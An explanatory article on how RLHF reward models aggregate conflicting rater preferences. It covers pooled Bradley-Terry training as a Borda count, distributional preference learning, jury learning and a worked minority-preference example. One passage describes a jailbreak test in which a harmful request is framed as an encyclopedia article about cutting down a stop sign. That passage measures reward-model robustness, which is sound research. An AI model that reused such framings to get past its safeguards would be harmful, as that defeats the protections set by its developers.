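# Minority rater preferences that conflict with safety norms, and how reward models should treat them

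## How ratings become a reward model, and where a group and a safety norm collide

Companies train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, partly on human judgement. People compare answers and mark the better one, and further training makes the model more likely to give answers of the preferred kind. People whose judgements are used in training or evaluation are called raters. Most disagreements between raters, such as those over length or tone, harm nobody. A harder case arises when a distinct group of raters consistently prefers content that conflicts with a safety norm. A safety norm is a rule or shared judgement, from a developer, a law or other raters, that some content is too harmful to produce. The group may be right that the content is harmless, or it may want something that hurts its own members or other people.

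The developer has to decide how much weight to give such a preference, and that decision takes effect in the reward model. The reward model learns from raters' judgements to score answers, and its scores then guide the language model's training.

### From a comparison to a trained model

The procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. First, the developer teaches a raw model, which only continues text, to answer questions. Next, the developer collects raters' preferences and trains a reward model on them. Finally, the language model writes many answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

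*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, an early and influential example of turning ratings into a reward model. The researchers hired about 40 contractors as raters. For each prompt, a rater ranked between four and nine answers, and the researchers broke every ranking into pairs, so a ranking of nine answers yielded 36 comparisons. They trained the reward model on rankings for some 33,000 prompts, then trained the language model to score well on it. They also penalized the language model for moving far from its starting point, because a model optimized hard enough for an imperfect score ends up exploiting the score's errors. The raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but to save money the researchers gave most comparisons to a single rater, so they could seldom see whether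 another rater would have chosen differently.

A reward model gives each answer a single number. To get from choices to numbers, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that dates from 1952. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a rater prefers the first is

$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

If the scores are 2 and 1, the gap is 1, e⁻¹ is about 0.37, and the probability that a rater picks the first answer is 1/1.37, or 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same probability, since only the gap matters. In training, each comparison adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's actual choice. Here the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picks the first answer and 1.31 if the rater picks the second. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the total penalty over all comparisons.

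We can also use the formula to work backwards from the raters' choices to the gap between the scores. If 73 of 100 raters choose the first answer, and nothing else constrains the two scores, the penalty is smallest at a gap of almost exactly 1. Two quite different populations would produce this same gap. In one, all 100 raters lean towards the first answer, and each would pick the second about 27 times in 100. In the other, 73 raters always want the first answer and 27 always want the second.

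Standard practice assumes something like the first population. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that it treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noisy readings of one common truth. When raters hold opposed views, fitting the scores in effect settles their dispute, and under ideal conditions it ranks the answers as the Borda count, an old voting rule, would. A plain comparison also doesn't record how much a rater cares, so a slight preference and a strong aversion look the same in the data.

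The last step of training can turn a small gap between two answers' scores into a large difference in how often the model gives them. In the idealised case that Halpern and colleagues analyse, the trained model's odds of giving one answer over another equal the starting odds multiplied by e^(β × gap), where β sets how strongly training favours higher-scoring answers. Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often, 27 raters in 100 prefer the second, and the first scores higher by 1. With β at 1, the trained model gives the first answer 2.7 times as often as the second. With β at 5, it does so 148 times as often, and the answer those 27 raters prefer almost disappears from the output.

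In the November 2026 version of the book, Lambert treats RLHF as one part of "post-training", alongside newer methods that reward a model for answers a program can check. Some developers also skip the separate reward model and train directly on the comparisons (direct preference optimization), and some have another AI model make the comparisons using a written constitution of principles. Neither change removes the difficulty. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), direct preference optimization replaces the explicit reward model with an implicit one and supplies no theory of whose preferences count. A constitution, as Halpern and colleagues remark, is itself the result of someone aggregating principles, and someone must still decide what happens when those principles conflict.

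### What a rater's choice means

Each row in a comparison dataset holds a prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one, but usually not the rater's reason for the choice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that such data are not ground truth the way labels in a mathematical dataset are, because raters' judgments depend on their instructions, their culture and often time pressure.

You can't tell from a label alone whether a rater was expressing her own preference or applying a written policy. A rater who enjoys a crude joke will pick it if the developer asks which answer she likes, but reject it if asked which answer fits a policy that forbids it. Both choices are honest, and the dataset stores them in the same format. Two raters may also reject the same joke for different reasons, one because she dislikes it and the other because the policy forbids it.

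The instructions raters receive make a large difference to how much they agree. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 60 raters to three groups of 20 and gave each group the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group said whether they personally found each post hateful. The second used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition of hate speech. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement), was 0.20 in the first group, 0.78 in the second and 0.15 in the third. Asking about criteria did not raise agreement by itself, apparently because raters without detailed guidelines fell back on their own views. This was one small experiment on one kind of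 content.

Röttger and colleagues call the two kinds of task descriptive and prescriptive, and argue that dataset builders should choose one. Developers often have not. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic largely let raters use their own intuitions about what "helpful" and "harmful" mean, and the raters agreed with the company's researchers only about 63% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues instead screened raters partly for agreement with the researchers, and acknowledged that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as well as the raters'. Even so, their raters put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A useful answer to a dangerous request could therefore be preferred in training but rated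 lower in evaluation, even by the same rater.

How a developer may treat a dissenting group of raters depends on the raters' role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three. In the first, raters apply the developer's own judgement to cases the developer has no time to review, so a group that consistently departs from the policy is making mistakes, which the developer can overrule. In the second, raters provide evidence about what is harmful or what a community finds offensive, so a consistent departure is information, possibly about harms that only people in a certain position can see. In the third, raters have a kind of authority as a representative sample of the public, so their judgement counts because of who they are, even where the developer thinks they are wrong.

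Coyne complains that many, if not most, published instructions leave raters to guess which role they have, so the resulting labels mix all three. This matters for minority groups (raters who are fewer than the rest and share a preference, whether or not they share a demographic trait). A developer who claims to consult the public but drops raters who disagree with the staff removes the minority's choices before training the reward model.

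Asking raters more precise questions helps up to a point. In the project described in *Safe RLHF* (2023), raters labelled helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They agreed with one another 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on harmlessness, against 61.65% when they gave one overall preference. Separate harm labels also make it possible to train a cost model, which scores how harmful an answer is and limits what the reward model can favour. But a rater who marks an answer as harmful may still be reporting either a personal reaction or a rule. Pairwise choices also give raters no way to separate what they want for themselves from their view of the public good, as Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026).

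### Three kinds of conflict

Suppose now that the labels do record what raters want. A group's preference can conflict with a safety norm in three ways, and the case for overriding the preference is different in each.

In a disputed harm, the group denies that the content is harmful. For example, members of a group may use a word that began as a slur against them as a friendly term among themselves. Raters from the group prefer an answer that uses the word, but the developer's policy lists it as hate speech. Such disputes are common on some subjects and rare on others. Röttger and colleagues cite a study of eight countries in which views on the harm of sexually explicit language varied strongly, but people in every country considered support for mass murder or human trafficking very harmful.

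In a case of harm to members, any harm falls mainly on the people who want the content. For example, raters from an online community devoted to extreme fasting might prefer answers that encourage longer fasts than any doctor would allow. In a case of harm to outsiders, the harm falls on people outside the group. Raters hostile to immigrants from a certain country, for instance, might prefer jokes that demean those immigrants.

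These categories can overlap because disputed harm concerns whether there is any harm, while the other two concern who bears it. For example, a group that enjoys demeaning jokes may also claim that the jokes hurt nobody. Deciding which category a real case belongs in is then part of the dispute.

The distinctions have a background in moral philosophy. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes several things an AI system might follow, including a person's instructions, preferences, interests and values. In the fasting example, preferences conflict with interests, while in the jokes example, one group's preferences conflict with other people's claims to decent treatment. Gabriel says there may need to be limits on what AI does for a person, because people could use it to harm themselves or to deliberately harm others. Gabriel adds that learning from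 people's choices cannot settle where those limits go, because people can be mistaken.

Ordinary users disagree about such limits. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed 1,500 short statements from people in 75 countries about how an AI model should behave. Some respondents asked for guardrails and others rejected them, in some cases as "censorship" or "political correctness". The statements averaged 40 words and record what came to mind first. They also come from individuals, and scattered individuals who dislike guardrails do not make up a group with a consistent preference.

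### Pluralism and its limits

Pluralistic alignment means trying to train AI to represent or serve people with differing values instead of one average person. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three forms. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. A steerable model faithfully takes on one perspective the user or developer specifies. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer about as often as a chosen population would.

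*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the same three forms, and it classes reward models for particular users as steerable.

None of the three settles what to do about a preference for harmful content. Sorensen and colleagues allow safety restrictions on what counts as a "reasonable" answer, which leaves the decision to whoever writes the restrictions. They say that developers may want to forbid steering towards some perspectives, such as hate speech, but admit that the choice of which to forbid can be subjective or arbitrary. The problem is worst for matching a population, because if a tenth of the population would give a hateful answer, a model that matches it perfectly gives that answer a tenth of the time. They suggest limiting such a model to reasonable answers, which again requires someone to decide what is reasonable.

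### A worked example

We can compare the proposals on equal terms using a small example with invented numbers. Of 100 raters, 80 belong to a majority and 20 to a minority. A language model can answer a request in three ways. Answer A is neutral, answer B uses the minority's reclaimed language, and answer C demeans a third group, to which none of the raters belongs. Utility is how much a rater values an answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. All raters within the majority have the same utilities, as do all raters within the minority.

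| Answer | Utility to each majority rater | Utility to each minority rater | True harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: neutral | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| B: reclaimed language | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| C: demeans a third group | 0 | 1.0 | 1 |

The majority ranks the answers A, B, C, and the minority ranks them in exactly the opposite order. B stands for a disputed harm in which the minority happens to be right, since its true harm is 0. C stands for harm to outsiders. (Harm to members has no row, and needs separate treatment.)

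The table is deliberately unrealistic in two ways. First, it treats one person's 0.8 as comparable with another's, whereas real comparisons show only the order of a rater's preferences. A minority rater's choice of C over B, for a gain of 0.2, is recorded the same way as a choice of B over A, for a gain of 0.6. Second, it has a column for true harm, which no developer knows. Developers instead have a policy, some raters' opinions about harm and perhaps a cost model trained on those opinions, and any of these could score B as harmful or C as harmless.

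### Five views and four questions

There are five main views on how a reward model should treat a preference like the minority's. The first is to train one pooled reward model for all raters and rely on a shared aversion to unsafe content. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) proves that this aversion will prevail if all users share it and it is large enough compared with their individual tastes. The second, jury learning, has the developer choose openly whose judgement decides, and in what proportions. The third is to train a group reward model for each group, which predicts only that group's judgements. The fourth is to set some fixed limits on content that no rater's or user's preference can lift. The fifth keeps the group reward models and places them all under one shared limit on harm.

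Much of the disagreement between these views comes down to four questions, two of them about facts that are hard to establish:

1. Is the group preference real? Twenty raters who pick C might share a settled taste, or they might have misread a vague instruction, and separate reward models make little sense for a group that exists only in the noise.
2. Is the policy right about the harm? Fixed limits protect the third group from C if the policy is accurate, and silence the minority's harmless speech in B if it is not.
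3. Does a preference for harming others count? Even if the minority sincerely values C at 1.0, one may doubt that this number belongs in any sum.
4. Does deliberation narrow the conflict? Raters usually judge alone and quickly, and if they would judge differently after hearing from the people whom C demeans, it is unclear which of their judgements a reward model ought to learn.

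## One reward model for all raters

The simplest way to treat a minority group's preference is to train a pooled reward model on everyone's judgements, without regard to who gave them. Standard RLHF already works this way, and the approach has advantages.

A pooled reward model holds every user to one standard, which the developer can publish and outsiders can criticise. Because the developer doesn't sort people into groups, it doesn't have to ask raters about their religion or ethnicity, or guess which group a new user belongs to. It also avoids building a group reward model for the most hostile raters, which, if it worked well, would predict what they would like to read.

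Pooling also suits safety because people share many safety judgements, such as the view that content supporting mass murder is very harmful. A rater who prefers such content has probably slipped or misread the task, and pooling many judgements corrects the mistake. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) support this in *Distributional Preference Learning* by proving that pooled training ranks answers by their average utility if raters' departures from the average are random noise of the same kind for every answer. A group that consistently likes one sort of content breaks this condition, because its members all depart from the average in the same direction and only on some answers.

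### When everyone shares the aversion

Qian Lin and Daniel Brown give the most precise defence of pooling in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, with their theorem that a shared aversion to unsafe behaviour will prevail. They treat a behaviour as a sequence of L steps, such as the movements of a robot. A chatbot's answer can count as a single step, with L = 1. At each step a rater receives a personal reward, which varies from rater to rater, and a shared reward, which is −K if the step is unsafe and 0 otherwise. Let R be the largest size that a personal reward can have, whether positive or negative. The theorem states that pooled training ranks every safe behaviour above every unsafe one if

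$$K > 2LR$$

A rater's personal rewards total at least −LR for a safe behaviour and at most LR for an unsafe one, so they can favour the unsafe behaviour by at most 2LR. The unsafe behaviour carries a penalty of at least K for the rater. If K is larger than 2LR, every rater prefers the safe behaviour, and pooled training with unlimited data reproduces any preference that all raters share. For a single answer with personal rewards between −1 and 1, K has to exceed 2.

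The argument assumes that every rater subtracts K for unsafe content, but a group that prefers such content doesn't. In the worked example, the minority values the demeaning answer C at 1.0 and the neutral answer A at 0.2, with no penalty for C. The claim that all raters prefer the safe answer is then false, and the rest of the proof depends on it. The theorem also assumes that all raters accept one list of unsafe behaviours, but a group that denies a harm has a shorter list. So the theorem shows that pooling preserves a consensus on safety where one exists, but it gives no guarantee where a group dissents.

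Lin and Brown acknowledge that they assume a consensus, and that larger crowds are more likely to include people with different safety criteria. They also sketch a weaker version in which raters agree on how harmful each behaviour is but tolerate different amounts of harm. The only behaviours that all raters then reject are those the most tolerant rater rejects, so if one small group tolerates everything, the consensus doesn't rule out any behaviour.

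Training can produce a reward model that contradicts a preference all raters share. The theorem assumes that the reward model can give each behaviour any score, but a real reward model computes all its scores from the same parameters, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that reward models of restricted form can rank an answer below one that every rater considers worse. The proofs don't show how common such cases are.

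### Pooled training as a vote

When raters disagree, training one reward model on their pooled choices in effect ranks the answers by Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for any "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is.

To see why, suppose the developer has unlimited data, compares every pair of answers equally often, and lets each answer take any score. Let p(a, c) be the share of raters who choose answer a over answer c. Training minimizes the Bradley-Terry penalty, and at the minimum a tiny change in a's score makes no difference to the total. Setting the derivative to zero gives, for every answer a,

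$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma(r_a - r_c) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The left side is the number of wins that the reward model predicts for a if a meets each other answer once. The right side is the number it actually gets, on average. Now add ½ to both sides, as if a had also met itself and tied. The left side becomes f(r_a), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r_c) over all the answers. This f is the same function for every answer, and it always rises with t, so an answer with more wins must have a higher score. Dividing the wins by n, the number of answers, gives the Borda count:

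$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1}{2} + \sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c)\right)$$

This proof follows the version by Halpern and colleagues, who trace the underlying identity to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. The developer may not have chosen the rule or even know about it. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that preference training applies voting rules, most notably Borda, even when its designers mean to stay neutral.

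In the worked example, 80% of raters choose A over B, 80% choose A over C, and 80% choose B over C. The Borda counts are

- A: (0.5 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.7
- B: (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.5
- C: (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.3

so A wins. Solving the equations for the scores themselves gives about 0.97 for A, 0 for B and −0.97 for C. If the language model starts out giving the three answers equally often, and training favours high scores strongly (β = 5), it ends up giving A about 130 times as often as B and about 16,500 times as often as C. Pooling has blocked the answer that demeans outsiders. It has also nearly eliminated the minority's reclaimed language, which harms nobody.

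C comes last because 80 of the 100 raters put it last, not because it is harmful. If raters from the minority group made up more than half of the total, C would come first. That could happen on a subject that mostly attracts raters from that group.

Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count tends to favour answers that most people can accept over answers that divide them, which is a point in favour of pooling. An example from Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrates this. Of three answers X, Y and Z, 60% of raters put X first and 40% put it last, while 90% prefer Y to Z. A majority prefers X to each of the others, but the Borda counts are 0.57 for X, 0.60 for Y and 0.33 for Z, so the compromise Y wins. A developer who worries about divisive content may welcome that. (Some developers replace each split with its majority verdict before training, which produces a different voting rule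 and would make X the winner.)

One drawback of the Borda count is that a third answer can change which of two others ranks higher. In the same example, X would beat Y by 0.55 to 0.45 without Z. Language models often produce many slight variants of one answer, and Halpern and colleagues report that adding such near-copies can change the scores that pooled training gives. The Borda count also gives raters an incentive to misreport their preferences.

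### How much data one group needs

Lin and Brown also prove a second theorem, on when one group's share of the data fixes the whole ranking. Take every pair of behaviours that the raters disagree about, and count how many other behaviours the group in question places strictly between the two. Let m be the smallest of these counts, and let n be the total number of behaviours. The pooled ranking matches the group's own ranking from top to bottom if the group's share of the data, p, satisfies

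$$p > \frac{n-1}{n+m}$$

The reasoning again uses the Borda count. If the group prefers a to b, each of its members adds at least m + 1 to a's lead in wins, and each other rater can subtract at most n − 1. The lead stays positive if p(m + 1) is larger than (1 − p)(n − 1), which rearranges to the formula.

With three answers and m = 0, the threshold is two thirds. The majority in the worked example supplies 80% of the data, so the scores follow its ranking exactly. The minority's ratings affect only the gaps between the scores. With 100 answers and m = 0, the threshold rises to 99%, because the theorem has to hold whatever the other raters prefer. Smaller shares are often enough. When two groups rank the answers in exactly opposite orders, without ties, a tighter version of the theorem lowers the threshold to one half, however many answers there are.

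To test the effect of imbalance, Lin and Brown trained reward models on simulated preferences in which one type of user supplied ten times as much data as each of the others. In one task, the dominant users wanted a simulated ball to have a speed of 0 and the others wanted a speed of 5, but all wanted it to stay out of forbidden areas. The pooled reward model scored safe movement above unsafe movement, as the first theorem predicts, but it gave too much reward to movement that suited the dominant users.

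The researchers then added the pooled reward to the reward for a new task, trying several weightings in six simulated environments. With balanced data, average task performance was 1.07, where 1 is the performance of a system with the true safety signal. With imbalanced data, it fell to 0.93, and safety violations rose from 0.35 to 0.45 of the number committed by a system that ignored safety. Too much data from one type of user therefore made the pooled reward less useful for safety as well as for taste.

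A small language test has the same structure as the worked example. The only request was to talk about a kind of pet, and the possible answers were about birds, dogs or cats. One simulated user supplied 80% of the data, and another supplied 20% and ranked the animals in the opposite order. Some answers also encouraged animal abuse, which both users rejected. The researchers then set tasks that required new rankings of the animals. When the pooled reward had a weight of 0.25 against the task's own reward, the system chose an answer encouraging abuse in 22% of tests. At a weight of 0.75, it stayed safe but did worse at the tasks.

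Neither user in this test preferred the abusive answers, so the test doesn't show what pooling does when a group wants unsafe content. All the labels in these experiments also came from formulas, and Lin and Brown say it is an open question whether real people's ratings contain the shared safety judgements their method relies on.

### Counting raters or weighing stakes

The Borda count reflects how many raters prefer an answer, but not how much the answer matters to them. Suppose the minority finds A deeply insulting, so that its utility for A is −3 instead of 0.2. The rankings and comparisons stay the same, so the Borda count still picks A. But B now has the higher expected utility, which here is the average utility over all raters.

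| Answer | Borda count | Average utility, original example | Average utility, minority values A at −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: neutral | 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| B: reclaimed language | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| C: demeans a third group | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Siththaranjan and colleagues explain the difference by showing that an answer's Borda count equals the average, over raters, of its position in each rater's own ranking, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each minority rater puts A last whether A is worth 0.2 or −3, so A's position doesn't change. The researchers illustrate the danger with an imaginary chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so pooled training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. This spares the majority a small annoyance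 but deprives poorer students of information they need to pay for college.

A better algorithm can't solve this using the same data. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone. Suppose half the raters prefer answer Q to answer P and the other half prefer P, so the comparisons split 50–50 however strongly each half feels. If the first half gain 3 from getting Q instead of P and the others lose 1, Q is better on average. If the first half gain 1 and the others lose 3, P is better.

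A defender of pooling can object to the −3, because utilities have no natural common scale. One way to treat people equally is to rescale each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1. The minority then values A at 0, B at 0.95 and C at 1. The averages become 0.80 for A and 0.67 for B, so A wins again. The argument for B thus depends on the claim that the minority has more at stake than the majority. That claim is easy to believe about the Pell Grant but harder to establish for a chatbot's choice of words.

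Weighing stakes also carries a risk. Starting from the original utilities, if the minority came to enjoy C so intensely that they valued it at more than 4.2, C would have the highest average utility. That average leaves out the loss to the people C demeans, because they are not among the raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. A Borda count limits that danger by capping how much any one rater can change an answer's score. Max-min training, which serves the worst-off group first, avoids adding up utilities but needs a separate model of each group's preferences.

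### Predicting a spread of scores

A developer can keep a pooled reward model and still try to find out where it hides a conflict. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. In one version it predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the probability that a rater prefers answer a to answer b is

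$$P(a \text{ preferred}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}\right)$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. In another version the model spreads its probability over ten fixed scores. The spread represents differences between raters or between their instructions. It doesn't shrink to zero as the data grow, unlike uncertainty that comes from having too few ratings.

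The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's comparisons, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They mixed the two sets and left each rater's criterion out of the reward model's input. At first the prompts revealed the criterion, because most of the harmful requests were in the harmlessness set. So the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion.

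They measured the hidden conflict with r², the share of total variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than the spread within each answer. It was 0.89 for helpfulness data alone, 0.77 for harmlessness data alone and 0.53 for the mixture. The method had detected that something was missing from its input, without a label identifying what. This is encouraging, but the conflict was between two instructions and was partly artificial. A conflict between two groups of people might be weaker.

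The spread of predicted scores also helped against jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving a harmful answer. One such prompt asks for an encyclopedia article about tools for cutting down a stop sign. The test used 187 pairs of answers, each with one safe and one harmful answer. An ordinary pooled reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer higher in 25% of pairs. Distributional models that used the average score did slightly worse, at 30% and 32%. Judging each answer by the bottom 1% of its predicted scores, which penalizes answers that some raters would rate very badly, lowered those rates to 20% and 13%. The models remained about as good at recognizing helpful answers.

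A wide spread is harder to interpret. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous two-way choices can't show whether raters have a lasting disagreement, waver at random, or have no preference but must pick something. Asking the same raters twice would help separate lasting disagreement from wavering. If the 80–20 split between A and B reflects two settled groups, two different raters will disagree 32% of the time, and a rater who answers the same question twice will never change sides. If every rater instead has an 80% chance of picking A each time, two different raters will still disagree 32% of the time, but a rater who answers twice will also change sides 32% of the time. An option to abstain would reveal the raters with no preference. Saravanan and colleagues have tested these remedies only on synthetic data.

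The size of the spread is also ambiguous. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note that doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the predicted choices unchanged. The r² figures don't change either, because both parts of the ratio grow by the same factor, but a rule such as "flag any answer with a spread above 2" would mean different things in different models. Fang and colleagues prove that two extra labels per answer fix the scale, one for whether the answer clears a low bar of quality and one for whether it clears a high bar. In their experiments they took these labels from other reward models or from AI judges, so the scale depends on how those models rate quality.

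The method also doesn't identify who disagrees. The formula treats the scores of two answers as independent, although the same rater judges both, so it can't represent the fact that the people who dislike A are the ones who like C. Judging answers by their lowest scores also gives a kind of veto to whoever dislikes an answer most, whatever the reason. In the worked example, a developer who knew the original utilities and applied this rule would choose B, because the least satisfied raters value B at 0.6, compared with 0.2 for A and 0 for C. But if the majority found the reclaimed language repellent and valued B at 0, the rule would choose A, even though B would be just as harmless.

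## Jury learning: choosing whose judgement decides

A reward model trained on pooled ratings weights each group by its share of those ratings, which may depend mostly on who signed up for the work. In jury learning, the developer sets the weights explicitly by choosing which people or groups sit on a jury and how many seats each gets, and trains a model to predict how that jury would vote.

Gordon and colleagues introduced jury learning in *Jury Learning* (2022) for classifiers that flag toxic comments. Like a reward model, such a classifier has to learn one score from people who disagree. Gordon and colleagues argue that no classifier can satisfy everyone, so somebody has to choose whose judgement it follows. A 60–40 split among raters doesn't settle that choice, because the 40% may have special reason to object.

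Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, describe the options as a spectrum from "democratic" to "expert-driven". They would put a question about community norms to everyone and a medical question to people with medical training. They also count lived experience as a kind of expertise, which makes some cases hard to place. In the fasting example, both doctors and long-time members of the fasting community could claim the expert seats, and choosing between them would largely determine the answer.

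### How a jury reaches a verdict

Gordon and colleagues used a dataset of 107,620 social media comments. Five people had rated each comment from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The raters, about 17,000 people, had also given details such as their race, gender and politics. If a rating of 1 or more counts as toxic, raters disagreed with one another about 36% of the time.

The method starts with a model that predicts each individual's ratings. Most raters had judged only about 20 comments, too few to train a separate model for each person, so the researchers trained one network on everyone's ratings and based each person's predictions partly on other raters' data. The network combines a numerical summary of the comment's text with one for the rater's groups and one for the individual rater. The individual summary lets the network learn where that person's ratings differ from those of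 others of the same race, gender or politics.

The network's predictions differed from a person's actual rating by 0.61 points on average for comments that were not in its training data. A standard classifier, which predicts one score per comment for everybody, was off by 0.90. A version of the network given a rater's groups but not their identity was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from modelling the individual. The standard classifier was also less accurate for some groups than others, with an average error of 1.12 for Black raters and 0.87 for white raters. Jury learning reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.60.

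Next, the developer allots the seats, normally twelve. A seat can go to a broad group such as women, a narrower one such as Black women with liberal politics, or a particular rater. The computer fills the seats by drawing raters at random from the groups, predicts each juror's rating and averages the twelve. It repeats this process, 100 times in the researchers' tests, and takes the median of the averages as the verdict. This "median of means" keeps a few odd jurors or bad predictions from deciding the outcome, though it can't correct an error that affects most of the jurors. The spread of the averages also shows how much the verdict depends on which members of a group are drawn.

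The jury's makeup can change with the topic. In one of the researchers' examples, six jurors are permanent, and the other six are women if the comment mentions #metoo or Black jurors if it mentions #blm.

The developer can also ask for the smallest change of seats that would reverse a verdict. Let pₖ be the number of seats that group k has now, p*ₖ the number it would have on the alternative jury, and sₖ the group's predicted rating. To turn a "not toxic" verdict into a "toxic" one, the computer looks for whole numbers of seats that solve

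$$\min_{p^*} \sum_k (p_k - p^*_k)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k p^*_k = 12, \quad \frac{1}{12}\sum_k p^*_k s_k > 1$$

Suppose a jury has nine men, with a predicted rating of 0.5, and three women, with a predicted rating of 1.9. The average is 0.85, so the comment passes. With eight men and four women the average is 0.97 and the comment still passes, but with seven men and five women it is 1.08 and the comment fails. When changing one or two seats would reverse a verdict, the verdict depends heavily on the developer's choice of jury, and anyone who wants to contest it can point to those seats.

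### The juries that moderators chose

To find out what juries people would pick, Gordon and colleagues surveyed 18 moderators of online communities, recruited through Discord and Reddit. Each moderator read sample comments and filled a twelve-seat jury for an imaginary platform, choosing jurors by race, gender and political affiliation. The researchers analysed 16 of the juries and dropped two in which the moderator had used the category "Other" to mean "anyone".

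The original raters were 74% white. On the moderators' juries, the share of non-white members was 2.9 times as large, or roughly three quarters of the seats, and the share of non-binary members was 31.5 times as large. On average, the juries' verdicts differed from the standard classifier's on 13.6% of comments. Raters disagreed about these comments more often than about the rest (46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2%). The jury model predicted the chosen jurors' own ratings with an average error of 0.62, compared with 1.05 for the standard classifier.

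The study is good evidence that when people choose a jury explicitly, they choose one quite different from the raters who happened to label the data. It is weaker evidence about how much the choice of jurors matters, because the comparison changed the underlying model as well as the jury. The jury model was more accurate even with the original mix of raters. On 550 comments with ten raters each, it missed the average rating by 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier. Some of the 13.6% may therefore reflect better prediction rather than the choice of jurors. The study also had few moderators, and none of them had to run a community under the jury they designed.

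### From predicted ratings to a jury of reward models

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) applies jury learning to language models. Each juror is a personal reward model, built as a weighted sum of a few scoring functions that all jurors share, so adding a juror only requires estimating that person's weights. The language model generates several answers to a request, the jurors rank them, and a voting rule picks the one the user sees.

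Freedman tested this on simulated raters from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, guessing how much weight raters in each period would give to six moral concerns, such as care, authority and purity. Juries of 30 chose among answers to questions on gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. When all jurors came from one century, four voting rules agreed on the most frequent winner in seven of nine cases. When each century had a third of the seats, the rules agreed on only one of the three questions.

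On gender equality and marriage, the answer the mixed juries chose depended on the voting rule. Plurality and instant-runoff voting, which rely on jurors' first choices, most often picked the answer that 16th-century juries favoured. The Borda count and Copeland's method, which counts head-to-head wins, most often picked the 20th-century favourite. This is probably because the 16th-century jurors ranked the answers much more alike than the others did, so their first choices weren't spread across many answers. A united minority with a third of the seats can then win under one rule and lose under another. These are simulations with hand-made values, and Freedman leaves open how to choose the jurors in practice.

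Other recent work focuses on the predictions themselves. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a public competition in which one task was to predict the label a particular rater would give. One team (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) found in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* that a general-purpose language model could do this effectively from examples in its prompt.

Knowing a rater's demographic group seems to help predict their ratings less than one might expect. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) trained language models to predict individual ratings. Adding gender, age, race and education brought no significant improvement, while training on a person's own ratings brought a relatively large one. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, made demographics more useful by sending each prediction to parts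 of a network that specialise in different groups. When they compared this design with jury learning on five datasets, jury learning often came second, but it did much worse on the toxicity data for which Gordon and colleagues had built it. Only 40% of raters in that dataset appeared in both the training and test data, against at least 85% in the other four, which may have hurt a method that relies on each person's past ratings.

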